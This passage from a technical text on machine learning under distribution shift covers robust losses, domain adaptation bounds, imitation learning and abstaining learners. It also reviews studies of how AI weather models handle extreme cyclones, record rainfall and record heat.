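Later papers disagree about the cause. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes the failures to training that stops too early because the arithmetic is not precise enough. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) plotted the residual and found it small at the training points but large between them, like the bumps between samples in the proof about uniform accuracy. When they trained on a grid of only 144 points, more precise arithmetic did not prevent this, but penalising the slope of the residual did. They accept that some harder equations also cause real optimisation problems.

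Engineers can detect overfitting by measuring the residual at fresh points, but this test will not reveal the problem that Wang and colleagues identified, because the mean squared residual can be tiny at those points too.

A network can also lower one part of the loss at the expense of another. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained pairs of networks on equations whose solutions must also satisfy an identity. One network in each pair satisfied the identity by construction, and the other was trained with only a small penalty for violating it. In 53 of 64 pairs, the second network had the lower equation residual but violated the identity too badly to be acceptable. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. Checking the identity before comparing residuals is an easy safeguard.

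### Losses that give more weight to dangerous errors

Developers can choose a loss that reflects what they fear most. To make underestimates of the pressure count more than overestimates, they can charge a for each bar of underestimate and b for each bar of overestimate:

loss = a·max(y − h(x), 0) + b·max(h(x) − y, 0).

The best prediction is then the level that the true pressure stays below with probability a/(a + b). With a = 99 and b = 1, this is the 99th percentile, so the surrogate will usually predict too high a pressure and cause more false alarms. Somebody also has to decide how many false alarms count as much as one missed danger. If b stays at 1, raising a from 1 to 99 makes the range of the loss up to 99 times as large, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires up to 9,801 times as many examples for the same ε.

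Another option is to minimise the average loss over the worst cases only. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Developers can compute it without sorting the cases, as

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α)·(expected value of max(loss − t, 0)) }.

In the example of 10,000 pressures, with α = 0.001, CVaR is the mean of the ten largest squared errors. The single bad prediction during the leak raises it from 0.25 to 10.2 bar². But only ten of the 10,000 examples determine the result, so it is noisy, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/α. A faulty sensor reading among those ten could also dominate training.

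If engineers can name the dangerous conditions, they can minimise the worst group's average instead:

max over groups g of (expected loss within g).

With leaks as a separate group, the second surrogate would score 100 bar² instead of 0.26. But every group needs enough examples. In the earlier calculation with δ = 0.001, measuring an error rate to within one percentage point required about 38,000 examples. If leaks make up 0.1 percent of inputs, collecting that many at random would take about 38 million draws, so engineers would have to produce or simulate leaks deliberately. As with conformal prediction, the protection covers only the conditions listed as groups.

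Distributionally robust training replaces the list of groups with a set of possible input distributions Q near the training distribution D, and minimises

max over Q of (expected loss when inputs come from Q).

If Q may make any input up to 1/α times as probable as it is under D, the worst-case expected loss over Q equals CVaR at level α. Allowing a larger set of distributions protects against more changes, but it can make the model worse on ordinary inputs because training must also account for mixtures that will never occur. The developers have to decide how far Q may move, as they do with PAC-Bayes bounds for shifted distributions. Because Q only reweights D, it cannot include conditions that D never produces.

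Adversarial training looks for the worst input close to each example. For a set U(x) of allowed changes to x, such as every sensor reading within 0.1 bar, it minimises

expected value of max over x′ in U(x) of loss(h(x′), y).

Each training step then includes a search for x′, which multiplies the computing time, and accuracy on unchanged inputs often falls. The formula also assumes that y remains the correct answer throughout U(x). This is false for a surrogate whose target changes quickly, so developers would have to run the original simulation again at each x′. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they could calculate a residual at any point without knowing the solution.

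A large network can fit every training example exactly. The mean loss, the CVaR and the worst group's average loss are then all zero on the training sample, so switching from one to another makes no difference.

### PAC learning with an adversary

The adversarial loss also changes which classes are PAC learnable. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, considered yes-or-no functions and ordinary i.i.d. examples. In their setting, a function fails at x if it gives the wrong answer anywhere in U(x), and its robust error is the probability of failing at a random x from D. They proved two results:

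- There is a class of VC dimension at most 1, with a suitable U, that no proper method can learn robustly from any number of examples. (A proper method must return a function from the class.)
- An improper method, which may return a function outside the class, can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension for any U.

The proof of the negative result resembles the no-free-lunch argument. It uses 3m points whose neighbourhoods don't overlap and where the correct answer is always "yes". Each relevant function in the class outputs "yes" at all of these points, but m of them have a weak spot next to them, which is a nearby input where the function outputs "no". The distribution D gives equal probability to 2m of the points and none to the rest, and one function in the class has no weak spots near those 2m.

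A sample of m examples leaves at least m of the 2m points unseen. A proper method can choose a function with no weak spots near the sample, but the sample does not determine which of the other points have positive probability. On average, at least half of the chosen function's weak spots are next to points with positive probability, so its robust error is at least about 1/4. The class contains such functions for every m, so no sample size is enough. A function that outputs "yes" everywhere would have zero robust error here, but it is not in the class.

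Adversarial training is a proper method because it normally searches for the member of the class with the smallest robust error on the sample. A finite VC dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, even though it gives that guarantee for empirical risk minimisation with the ordinary error rate. The improper method does have a guarantee, but *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser's thesis, notes that its sample size is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. Such a bound would be useless for a collision-avoidance network with a VC dimension of around 100,000.

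Robust error is still an average over inputs from D. A small value means that the component gives the right answers near most inputs from D, but it does not guarantee a right answer for an input outside all of their neighbourhoods.

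## What happens to the guarantee when the inputs change

A PAC guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the training distribution. In use, a component receives inputs from the deployment distribution, and engineers call any difference between these distributions "distribution shift". Some shifts are harmless, but others invalidate the guarantee completely.

### Three kinds of shift

- Covariate shift: some inputs become more or less frequent, but the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, an engineer trains a surrogate for a flow simulation on slow flows and then calls it mostly for fast ones.
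- Label shift: some correct outputs become more or less frequent, but the inputs that go with each output look the same as before. For example, half of a leak detector's training examples are simulated leaks, but in the plant only 0.1 percent of inputs are.
- Concept shift: the correct output for the same input changes. For example, a component predicts whether a solver will converge, and then the team upgrades the solver, which now converges on inputs where it used to fail.

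The average error may not reveal a label shift. If the detector catches 99 percent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal inputs, its error rate is 1 percent both in training and in the plant. But the share of its alarms that are real falls from 99 percent in training to 9 percent in the plant.

A fixed simulation always returns the same answer for the same input, but its surrogate can still face concept shift if it doesn't receive everything the simulation uses. Suppose the developers leave out the roughness of the pipe wall because it was constant in all the training runs. For a rougher pipe, the simulation would return a different pressure for the same recorded inputs.

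### How far the error can rise

Surrogate Q, from the earlier cooling-pipe example, is exact except during leaks, which make up 0.1 percent of its training inputs. If we count every miss of more than 1 bar as an error, its average error is 0.001. If the operator then installs Q in a simulator for accident drills, where 30 percent of inputs are leaks, the average error rises to 0.3, even though the surrogate and the physics have not changed.

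In general, suppose that no region of inputs is more than W times as probable in deployment as in training. The inputs on which a model errs form a region. If its training probability is at most ε, its deployment probability is at most W·ε, so

deployment error ≤ W·ε.

In the drills W is 300, and the bound of 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 is exact. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) states the same rule using the inverse ratio and points out two drawbacks.

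One limitation of the rule is that it needs a very small training error. To guarantee an error of at most 1 percent in the drills, developers would have to guarantee an error of at most one in 30,000 in training. If some function in the class is perfect, this takes about 300 times as many examples as a 1 percent guarantee in training. If the best function in the class errs on 1 percent of training inputs, the bound on the error in the drills is at least 300 percent, however much data they collect.

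The other drawback is that a finite W is a strong assumption. If a surrogate has 15 independent inputs and each has a range of values that becomes twice as likely, the chance that all 15 fall in those ranges at once is multiplied by 32,768. If an input follows a bell curve and its mean moves, no finite W exists, because the ratio of the two curves keeps growing in the tail. We can still calculate the worst case, in which all of the model's errors lie in that tail. A training error of 0.1 percent then becomes 1.8 percent if the mean moves by one standard deviation, 14 percent for two and 46 percent for three.

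A PAC guarantee does not bound the error in a region that had probability zero in the training distribution. If that distribution contains no leaks, a surrogate can have an average error of zero on it and still be wrong in every leak.

### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not need W. It compares the two distributions only as far as the hypothesis class H can tell them apart. For yes-or-no outputs, every h in H satisfies

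deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½·d + λ,

where "training error" means the average error on the training distribution.

- The training error is what an ordinary PAC guarantee limits.
- The divergence d compares the inputs. Half of it is the largest change in how often two functions in H disagree when we switch from training inputs to deployment inputs. If two functions disagree on 2 percent of training inputs and 12 percent of deployment inputs, the term ½·d is at least 0.10. Developers can estimate it from inputs alone, without knowing the correct outputs.
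- λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single function in H achieves. It is small if one function can do well on both distributions. Developers cannot measure it without correct outputs from deployment.

To prove the bound, let g be the function that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree in deployment at most ½·d more often than in training. Whenever they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong, so their training disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½·d plus λ, where λ is the sum of g's training and deployment errors.

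The bound can be exact for a leak detector that never reports a leak. Suppose H also contains a perfect detector, so λ is zero. The two detectors disagree on 0.1 percent of training inputs and 30 percent of drill inputs. If no other pair's disagreement changes by more, the bound is 0.001 + 0.299 = 0.3, which is the first detector's actual error rate in the drills.

For large networks, the bound is much less useful. Estimating d from m inputs from each distribution adds an allowance of

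4·√((2D·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m),

where D is the VC dimension. With D = 100,000, the earlier guess for a small collision-avoidance network, and a million inputs from each distribution, the allowance is 6.8, or 680 percent. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 900 billion inputs. A rich class can also make d large when the shift is harmless. If new sensors report one more decimal place, a large network may be able to separate old inputs from new ones by the extra digit alone, and ½·d is then close to 1.

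Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the bound by changing how the model is chosen. The method looks for an h such that, for every f in the class, h and f disagree in deployment at most s more often than f errs in training. Applying this to the function g that achieves λ gives

deployment error of h ≤ s + λ.

The training error of h no longer appears as a separate term. If the best function in the class errs on 2 percent of training inputs, this can improve the bound by up to about two percentage points. But λ remains, and Stavropoulos notes that developers generally cannot estimate it without the correct outputs for deployment inputs. With those outputs, they could measure the model's deployment error directly and would not need the bound.

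### Why covariate shift is not enough

By the bound above, a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that if a learner has labelled training examples but only unlabelled deployment inputs, covariate shift cannot replace either condition, whatever method the learner uses. Engineers often assume covariate shift because it seems to make old examples valid for new conditions.

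Their construction places training and deployment inputs on alternate points of a line. For example, a component might predict whether a solver will converge from the number of grid cells. Each function in H predicts convergence up to some number of cells and failure beyond it. The training runs use the 1,000 odd numbers below 2,000, and every run converges. In deployment, every run uses an even number.

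Any range of grid sizes contains almost as many odd numbers as even ones, so ½·d is at most 0.001. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no grid size occurs in both training and deployment, so none can change its correct output. But the solver may converge on all even grids or fail on all of them. The learner receives the same data in both cases and must return the same predictions. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. If the even grids fail, λ is about 1, because no function in H can fit both the odd grids and the even ones.

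A second construction makes λ small and the divergence large. The grids now have up to 10,000 cells, and training covers the whole range evenly. The solver converges up to 9,700 cells and fails between 9,700 and 9,900. Above 9,900, the training runs use only odd cell counts, and all converge. Deployment uses only even cell counts above 9,900, where again the solver may always converge or always fail. If it converges, a function that always predicts convergence has a training error of 2 percent and no deployment error. If it fails, a function that predicts convergence only up to 9,700 cells has a training error of 1 percent and no deployment error. So λ is at most 0.02 in both cases, but the learner still can't distinguish them.

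The same example shows why giving more weight to training runs that resemble deployment inputs can be risky. An ordinary learner chooses the limit of 9,700, which has the lowest training error, and predicts failure throughout deployment. A learner that counts only the training runs above 9,900 predicts convergence. One of them is wrong on every deployment input, and the data do not indicate which.

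Real solvers seldom alternate like this, but ruling it out is an assumption about smoothness. One simple method gives each deployment input the label of the nearest training input. Ben-David's 2012 talk presents a guarantee for this method that assumes covariate shift, a finite W and labels that rarely change between nearby inputs. With d inputs and m training examples, one term of the bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), so with 15 inputs, halving that term takes 65,536 times as many examples.

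Without smoothness, even a mild shift can make the number of examples needed for learning impractically large. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that this number can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs, even under covariate shift with W at most 2 and a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect function for deployment. With five single-precision inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 10²⁴ examples. The rule deployment error ≤ W·ε does not help here, because the class may contain no function with a small training error. Even the function that is perfect for deployment may be wrong on many training inputs.

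These are worst cases. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead averages a learner's deployment error over a probability distribution of possible tasks. A developer who uses this measure has to specify how probable each kind of shift is.

### Shift that the component causes

A component can also cause the shift when its outputs affect its next inputs, as in learned controllers and neural weather models. The i.i.d. assumption then fails even if nothing outside the component has changed.

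Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied controllers that learn to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the controller chooses a different action with average probability ε. A run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

controller's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²·ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. Because ε is an average over T steps, the probability of a mistake at the first step alone can be as high as T·ε. That mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the training guarantee does not apply and the controller may be wrong at all T steps. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore be as high as T·ε times T, or T²·ε. If first mistakes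 are spread evenly over the run, about half of the steps remain on average, so the expected number is about half as large.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per run, but compounding can raise this to 10. For a simulation with a million steps, ε would have to be 10⁻¹² to keep the bound at one mistake per run. Few learned components come near that rate, so the bound is of little use for long simulations.

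The remedy proposed by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is to train on the situations that the controller itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, works in rounds:

1. Train a controller on the expert's recordings.
2. Run it and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of them.
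4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train again and return to step 2.

If the controller has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most u·T·ε. With u = 1, the earlier 10 mistakes per run fall to 0.1. DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, an expert who can answer in unfamiliar situations, and a class of controllers that can fit all the collected examples. Developers of a surrogate often have such an expert, because they can run the original simulation from any state the surrogate reaches.

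In the T²·ε result, ε measures how often the controller's action differs at all from the expert's. A controller that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a rudder angle, almost never matches the expert exactly, so its ε would be 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error of 10⁻⁶ that grows by 5 percent per step exceeds 1 after 284 steps.

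More surprisingly, they proved that this can happen even when the system damps disturbances by itself and both the expert and the controller are smooth and deterministic. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings are not enough to tell the two apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other system. A controller that does nothing would be safe in both systems but would not copy the expert, while one that copies the expert closely would destabilise one of the two systems.

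This result does not apply to some controllers. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, errors grew much less when the controller chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without checking the state in between. Sufficiently varied recordings of the expert also help, as does knowing the system's equations. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from such recordings can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

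### Reweighting the examples

When covariate shift holds and developers know how much likelier each input has become, they can correct for the change. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in training).

The expected weighted loss on the training distribution then equals the expected loss in deployment. For surrogate Q in the drills, each leak gets a weight of 300 and every other input a weight of 0.7. The weighted error rate is 0.001 × 300 = 0.3, which equals Q's error rate in the drills.

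Importance weighting makes the estimate noisy. A sample of 10,000 training inputs contains only about ten leaks, so the estimate of 0.3 is typically off by about 0.09. About 23 labelled examples from the drills would give the same accuracy. Importance weighting also fails if deployment includes inputs that never occur in training, because there are no examples of them to weight.

Developers seldom know the weights exactly, and Ben-David warns that learning them may take an unrealistic number of deployment inputs. Developers of surrogates choose the training inputs themselves, so they know the denominator of each weight, but they still have to know how often each input will occur in use.

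Label shift is easier to correct because it needs only one weight for each possible output. The leak detector reports a leak in 99 percent of leaks and 1 percent of normal inputs. If it raises an alarm on a share q of the inputs in a plant, and leaks make up a share p, then q = 0.99·p + 0.01·(1 − p), so

p = (q − 0.01) / 0.98.

An alarm rate of 1.098 percent therefore implies that 0.1 percent of inputs are leaks, and nobody has to label any inputs. The calculation is wrong if real leaks look different from the simulated ones.

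Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same weights to prediction intervals. It gives the error on each calibration example a share proportional to w(x), whereas ordinary conformal prediction gives them all equal shares. The new input, whose error is unknown, also gets a share. The half-width of the interval is the smallest error for which the shares of all calibration errors up to that size total at least 1 − α. If the new input's share exceeds α, the interval is infinite.

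Suppose surrogate Q has 999 calibration examples, one of them a leak, and α = 0.05. During normal operation in the drills, the zero errors have only 70 percent of the total weight, so the interval must widen to ±10 bar to include the error from the leak. A new leak has 23 percent of the total weight, so its interval is infinite. Making it finite would take roughly 5,700 calibration examples. The method restores 95 percent coverage, again only on average over inputs, if the weights are correct and covariate shift holds.

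### Learners that may abstain

If the weights are unknown, a component can instead decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues gave this idea a PAC-style definition in 2020, called PQ learning. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, state it as follows. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and returns a model h together with a selector that accepts or rejects each input. With probability at least 1 − δ:

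- the selector rejects at most a fraction ε of training inputs;
- the probability that a deployment input is both accepted and misclassified is at most ε.

This guarantee holds for any deployment distribution, including one that shares no inputs with training. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues first fits h to the training examples. It then searches the class for a function that agrees with h on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. The selector rejects the inputs where they disagree, and the search continues until it finds no more of these functions. If h were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the search would not have stopped, because the correct function would be one it could still find.

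That argument requires the correct function to belong to the class and stay the same in deployment, which makes λ zero. In the first solver example, if all even grids failed, the correct function would alternate between odd and even numbers and lie outside the class. The selector would then accept nearly all even grids, and h would be wrong on them.

The definition puts no limit on how many deployment inputs the selector rejects. If no region becomes more than W times as likely in deployment, the rejected share is at most W·ε. In the drills, with ε = 0.001, this bound allows the selector to reject every leak. Rejecting them all would be right for surrogate Q, but an operator who needs a pressure reading during a leak would have to get it from another source.

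The search can also take too long, because it requires finding the functions that best fit the data, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes of functions. Researchers have found faster methods for well-behaved training distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that fits a polynomial to the training examples, then builds a selector that rarely rejects training inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to controllers that copy an expert in a system whose behaviour has changed.

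### Testing for harmful shift first

A learner can also judge the whole batch of deployment inputs before it releases a model. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require the learner either to reject the batch or to accept it and return a model. With high probability:

- if the learner accepts, the model's deployment error is at most ε;
- if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

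The second condition prevents a learner from meeting the first by rejecting everything. The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations. If all the moments of the new inputs up to some degree nearly match those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial of that degree to the training examples and uses its sign as the answer.

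Matching moments up to degree 2k is enough if the correct function lies everywhere between two polynomials of degree at most k whose mean squared difference on the training distribution is small. The squared difference is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on those moments. If they match, the average is also small on deployment inputs, and the correct function is close to both polynomials there. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the full deployment distribution.

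Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that this works for half-spaces, decision trees and some other simple classes when the training inputs follow a bell curve or are independent fair bits. They make no assumption about the deployment inputs. If no function in the class is perfect, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, and they proved that no method of this type can avoid that growth. For some classes, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of inputs, whereas ordinary PAC learning needs time exponential in roughly the square root of that number. A learner may also reject a harmless shift, because it is required to accept only if the training and deployment distributions are the same.

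*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the method to numerical outputs, including efficient learning of sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. These are still far from the networks engineers use as surrogates. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the training distribution, testing a whole batch is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. For half-spaces, both are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

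However, they also found an efficient method for half-spaces when the learner can obtain the correct output at inputs of its choice before it receives the deployment batch. Developers of surrogates can obtain these outputs by running the original simulation, so the hardness result may matter less to them than to developers who have only a fixed set of measurements.

### Limiting how far the inputs can move

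Engineers who cannot list the likely changes may still be able to bound their size. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) measures the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every disturbance increases by 0.08, the Wasserstein distance is 0.08. Unlike W, this distance can be small even when deployment includes inputs that had probability zero in training.

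They assume that the distance is at most ρ and that the cost of running a controller K changes by at most L(K) per unit change in the disturbances. The shift can then raise the expected cost by at most ρ·L(K). Adding this to a PAC-Bayes bound for controllers drawn at random from a distribution Q, with prior P and n training examples, gives

mean deployment cost ≤ mean sample cost + ρ·(mean of L) + √(2·(mean of σ²)·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

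Here σ measures how widely a controller's cost varies under the training distribution. The cost needs no upper limit, but very large costs must be rare enough. For a linear system, Herceg and Antunes can compute L from the system's equations as the largest factor by which the controlled system amplifies a disturbance. Training can then favour controllers with a small L, which are less sensitive to the shift.

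They tested the method on a simulated object whose position and velocity a controller corrects over ten steps. Each disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.02, and ρ was 0.08. When they shifted the mean of the disturbances, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was lower than the actual cost for every sample size they tried. The new bound held, and the controllers trained with it also performed better. But they chose a shift within the assumed limit, so the test does not show how an engineer would find the right ρ for a real machine. The bound would also be useless for a surrogate such as Q, whose error jumps by 10 bar when a leak begins, because L would be very large.

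Engineers can also design a controller to keep the shift small. In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) add a feedback controller that counteracts differences between the real system and the model used in training. They prove that the distribution of the real system's states then stays within a calculable Wasserstein distance of the distribution the model predicts. This limit follows from the control design and from assumptions about the physical system, so engineers do not have to guess it from the training data.

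## Evidence from scientific models used outside their training data

Scientists often build models to go beyond their data, whereas a controller can keep a machine close to its training conditions. Chemists use interatomic potentials to study materials that nobody has made, forecasters need warnings of storms stronger than any on record, and climate researchers study an atmosphere several degrees warmer than today's. Many scientists also run simulations far longer than the calculations that supplied the training data. Distribution shift is therefore normal in science. Researchers can often measure how much it reduces accuracy by comparing a model's predictions with later observations or slower physics-based simulations.

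### Forecasting cyclones stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network that has seen only weak cyclones can forecast strong ones. They used FourCastNet, a neural weather model that advances the state of the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. The training data came from ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre. Normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and in ERA5 a cyclone of Category 5, the strongest class, falls below roughly 970 hPa. The researchers prepared five training sets:

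| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | nothing |
| No strong cyclones | every global snapshot with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly Categories 3 to 5 |
| Random removal | the same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without such cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

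They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights. They then forecast each of the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023 using 51 slightly different starting states.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the networks trained on full or randomly thinned data predicted pressures below 970 hPa in almost all of their 255 forecasts. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm and no sign of an error. The results for the other 19 cyclones were similar. When the researchers started the networks trained without strong cyclones from a cyclone that was already very strong, the forecast weakened it towards the pressures in the training data. A few of these networks' forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation was becoming unstable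 and later blew up.

The networks trained with randomly removed data did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller sample did not cause the failure. Standard test scores did not reveal the failure. All three kinds of network had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones, and they predicted the paths of strong cyclones about equally well. Cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the grid in global climate simulations, according to a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a network's error grew tenfold throughout that area and stayed the same elsewhere, its global average error would rise by only 4.5 percent.

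The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than the networks trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of the 13 cyclones in the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on the full data. They had evidently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans, although their inputs implicitly reveal the location. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. All the training sets contained plenty of these storms, with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air instead of from condensing water vapour, so their low pressure goes with a different pattern of winds.

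It is unclear whether a physical constraint would have prevented the failure. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient and the wind nearly balance each other. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the network had been trained on strong cyclones, so the violation does not explain why only one group failed. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of strong cyclones in the training data. They tested only one model, and not the newest, because each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They also warn that other kinds of extreme weather may behave differently.

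Newer models still tend to forecast strong cyclones as too weak, even though their training data include such storms. Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2025, the best AI ensemble forecast position better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones, but its peak winds were too low at short and intermediate lead times. A cyclone's position depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are not rare.

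### Unprecedented rain and record heat

In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast, a neural weather model, predicted 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi, another neural weather model, got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 mm.

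GraphCast's forecast for Dubai may not have been extrapolation, because the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. Sun and colleagues call learning from such cases "translocation". They also showed that the forecast depends slightly on inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, so the network can connect distant regions. This evidence is indirect, because retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have taken too much computation. Still, GraphCast underestimated the hemisphere's heaviest storms of this type, for which the training data contain few or no examples.

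*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a removal test. The researchers' model, StormGen, generates a whole storm's rainfall from its first hours. They withheld from training 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

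StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The researchers instructed it to produce a storm from an extreme class, and they wanted plausible scenarios for planning flood defences, not a forecast. They also chose the withheld storms by the combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could still contain storms that were extreme in only one of the two.

Record-breaking temperatures and winds provide far more test cases than individual storms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected about 249,000 instances from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a land grid point broke the local record for that month since 1979. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over all days than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES was more accurate in the record-breaking cases at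 almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that an ideal forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. The models minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and the best possible forecast of the mean accounts for 90 percent of their variance. Days that turn out 4 standard deviations above normal then have an average forecast of 3.6, and days that turn out 5 above have an average forecast of 4.5. The shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.5 because we picked the days after seeing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also picking cases in which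 the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

Given that objection, a fairer comparison is between ensembles. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored two-day forecasts in 2022 on how well each ensemble predicted the part of the distribution beyond the old record. All four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperature, by 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. Three also scored better on wind, but the smallest scored 29 percent worse. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted the heat records that lay above every member of an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of the records in this way, depending on lead time, and the two AI ensembles missed 9 to 21 percent.

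These results make it hard to maintain that AI forecasts of record heat are worse in general, but the evidence has weak points. About 99 percent of one ensemble's improvement on heat came from cases in which no record was broken, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that did not occur. The results also depend heavily on the choice of reference data. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that some rankings reverse when only the reference changes.

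A temperature that sets a local record may still fall within the range of a global model's training data. Temperatures near 40 °C were unprecedented in London in July 2022 but ordinary in southern Spain, which the same training data cover. For this reason, Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Studies of local records can show which forecast is more useful, but they do not control what the model was trained on, as the cyclone experiment did. Messori, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) and still judged physics-based models better at forecasting records. However, only a handful of those studies addressed records, and almost all of these tested models that give a single forecast.

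### Interatomic potentials that are too soft

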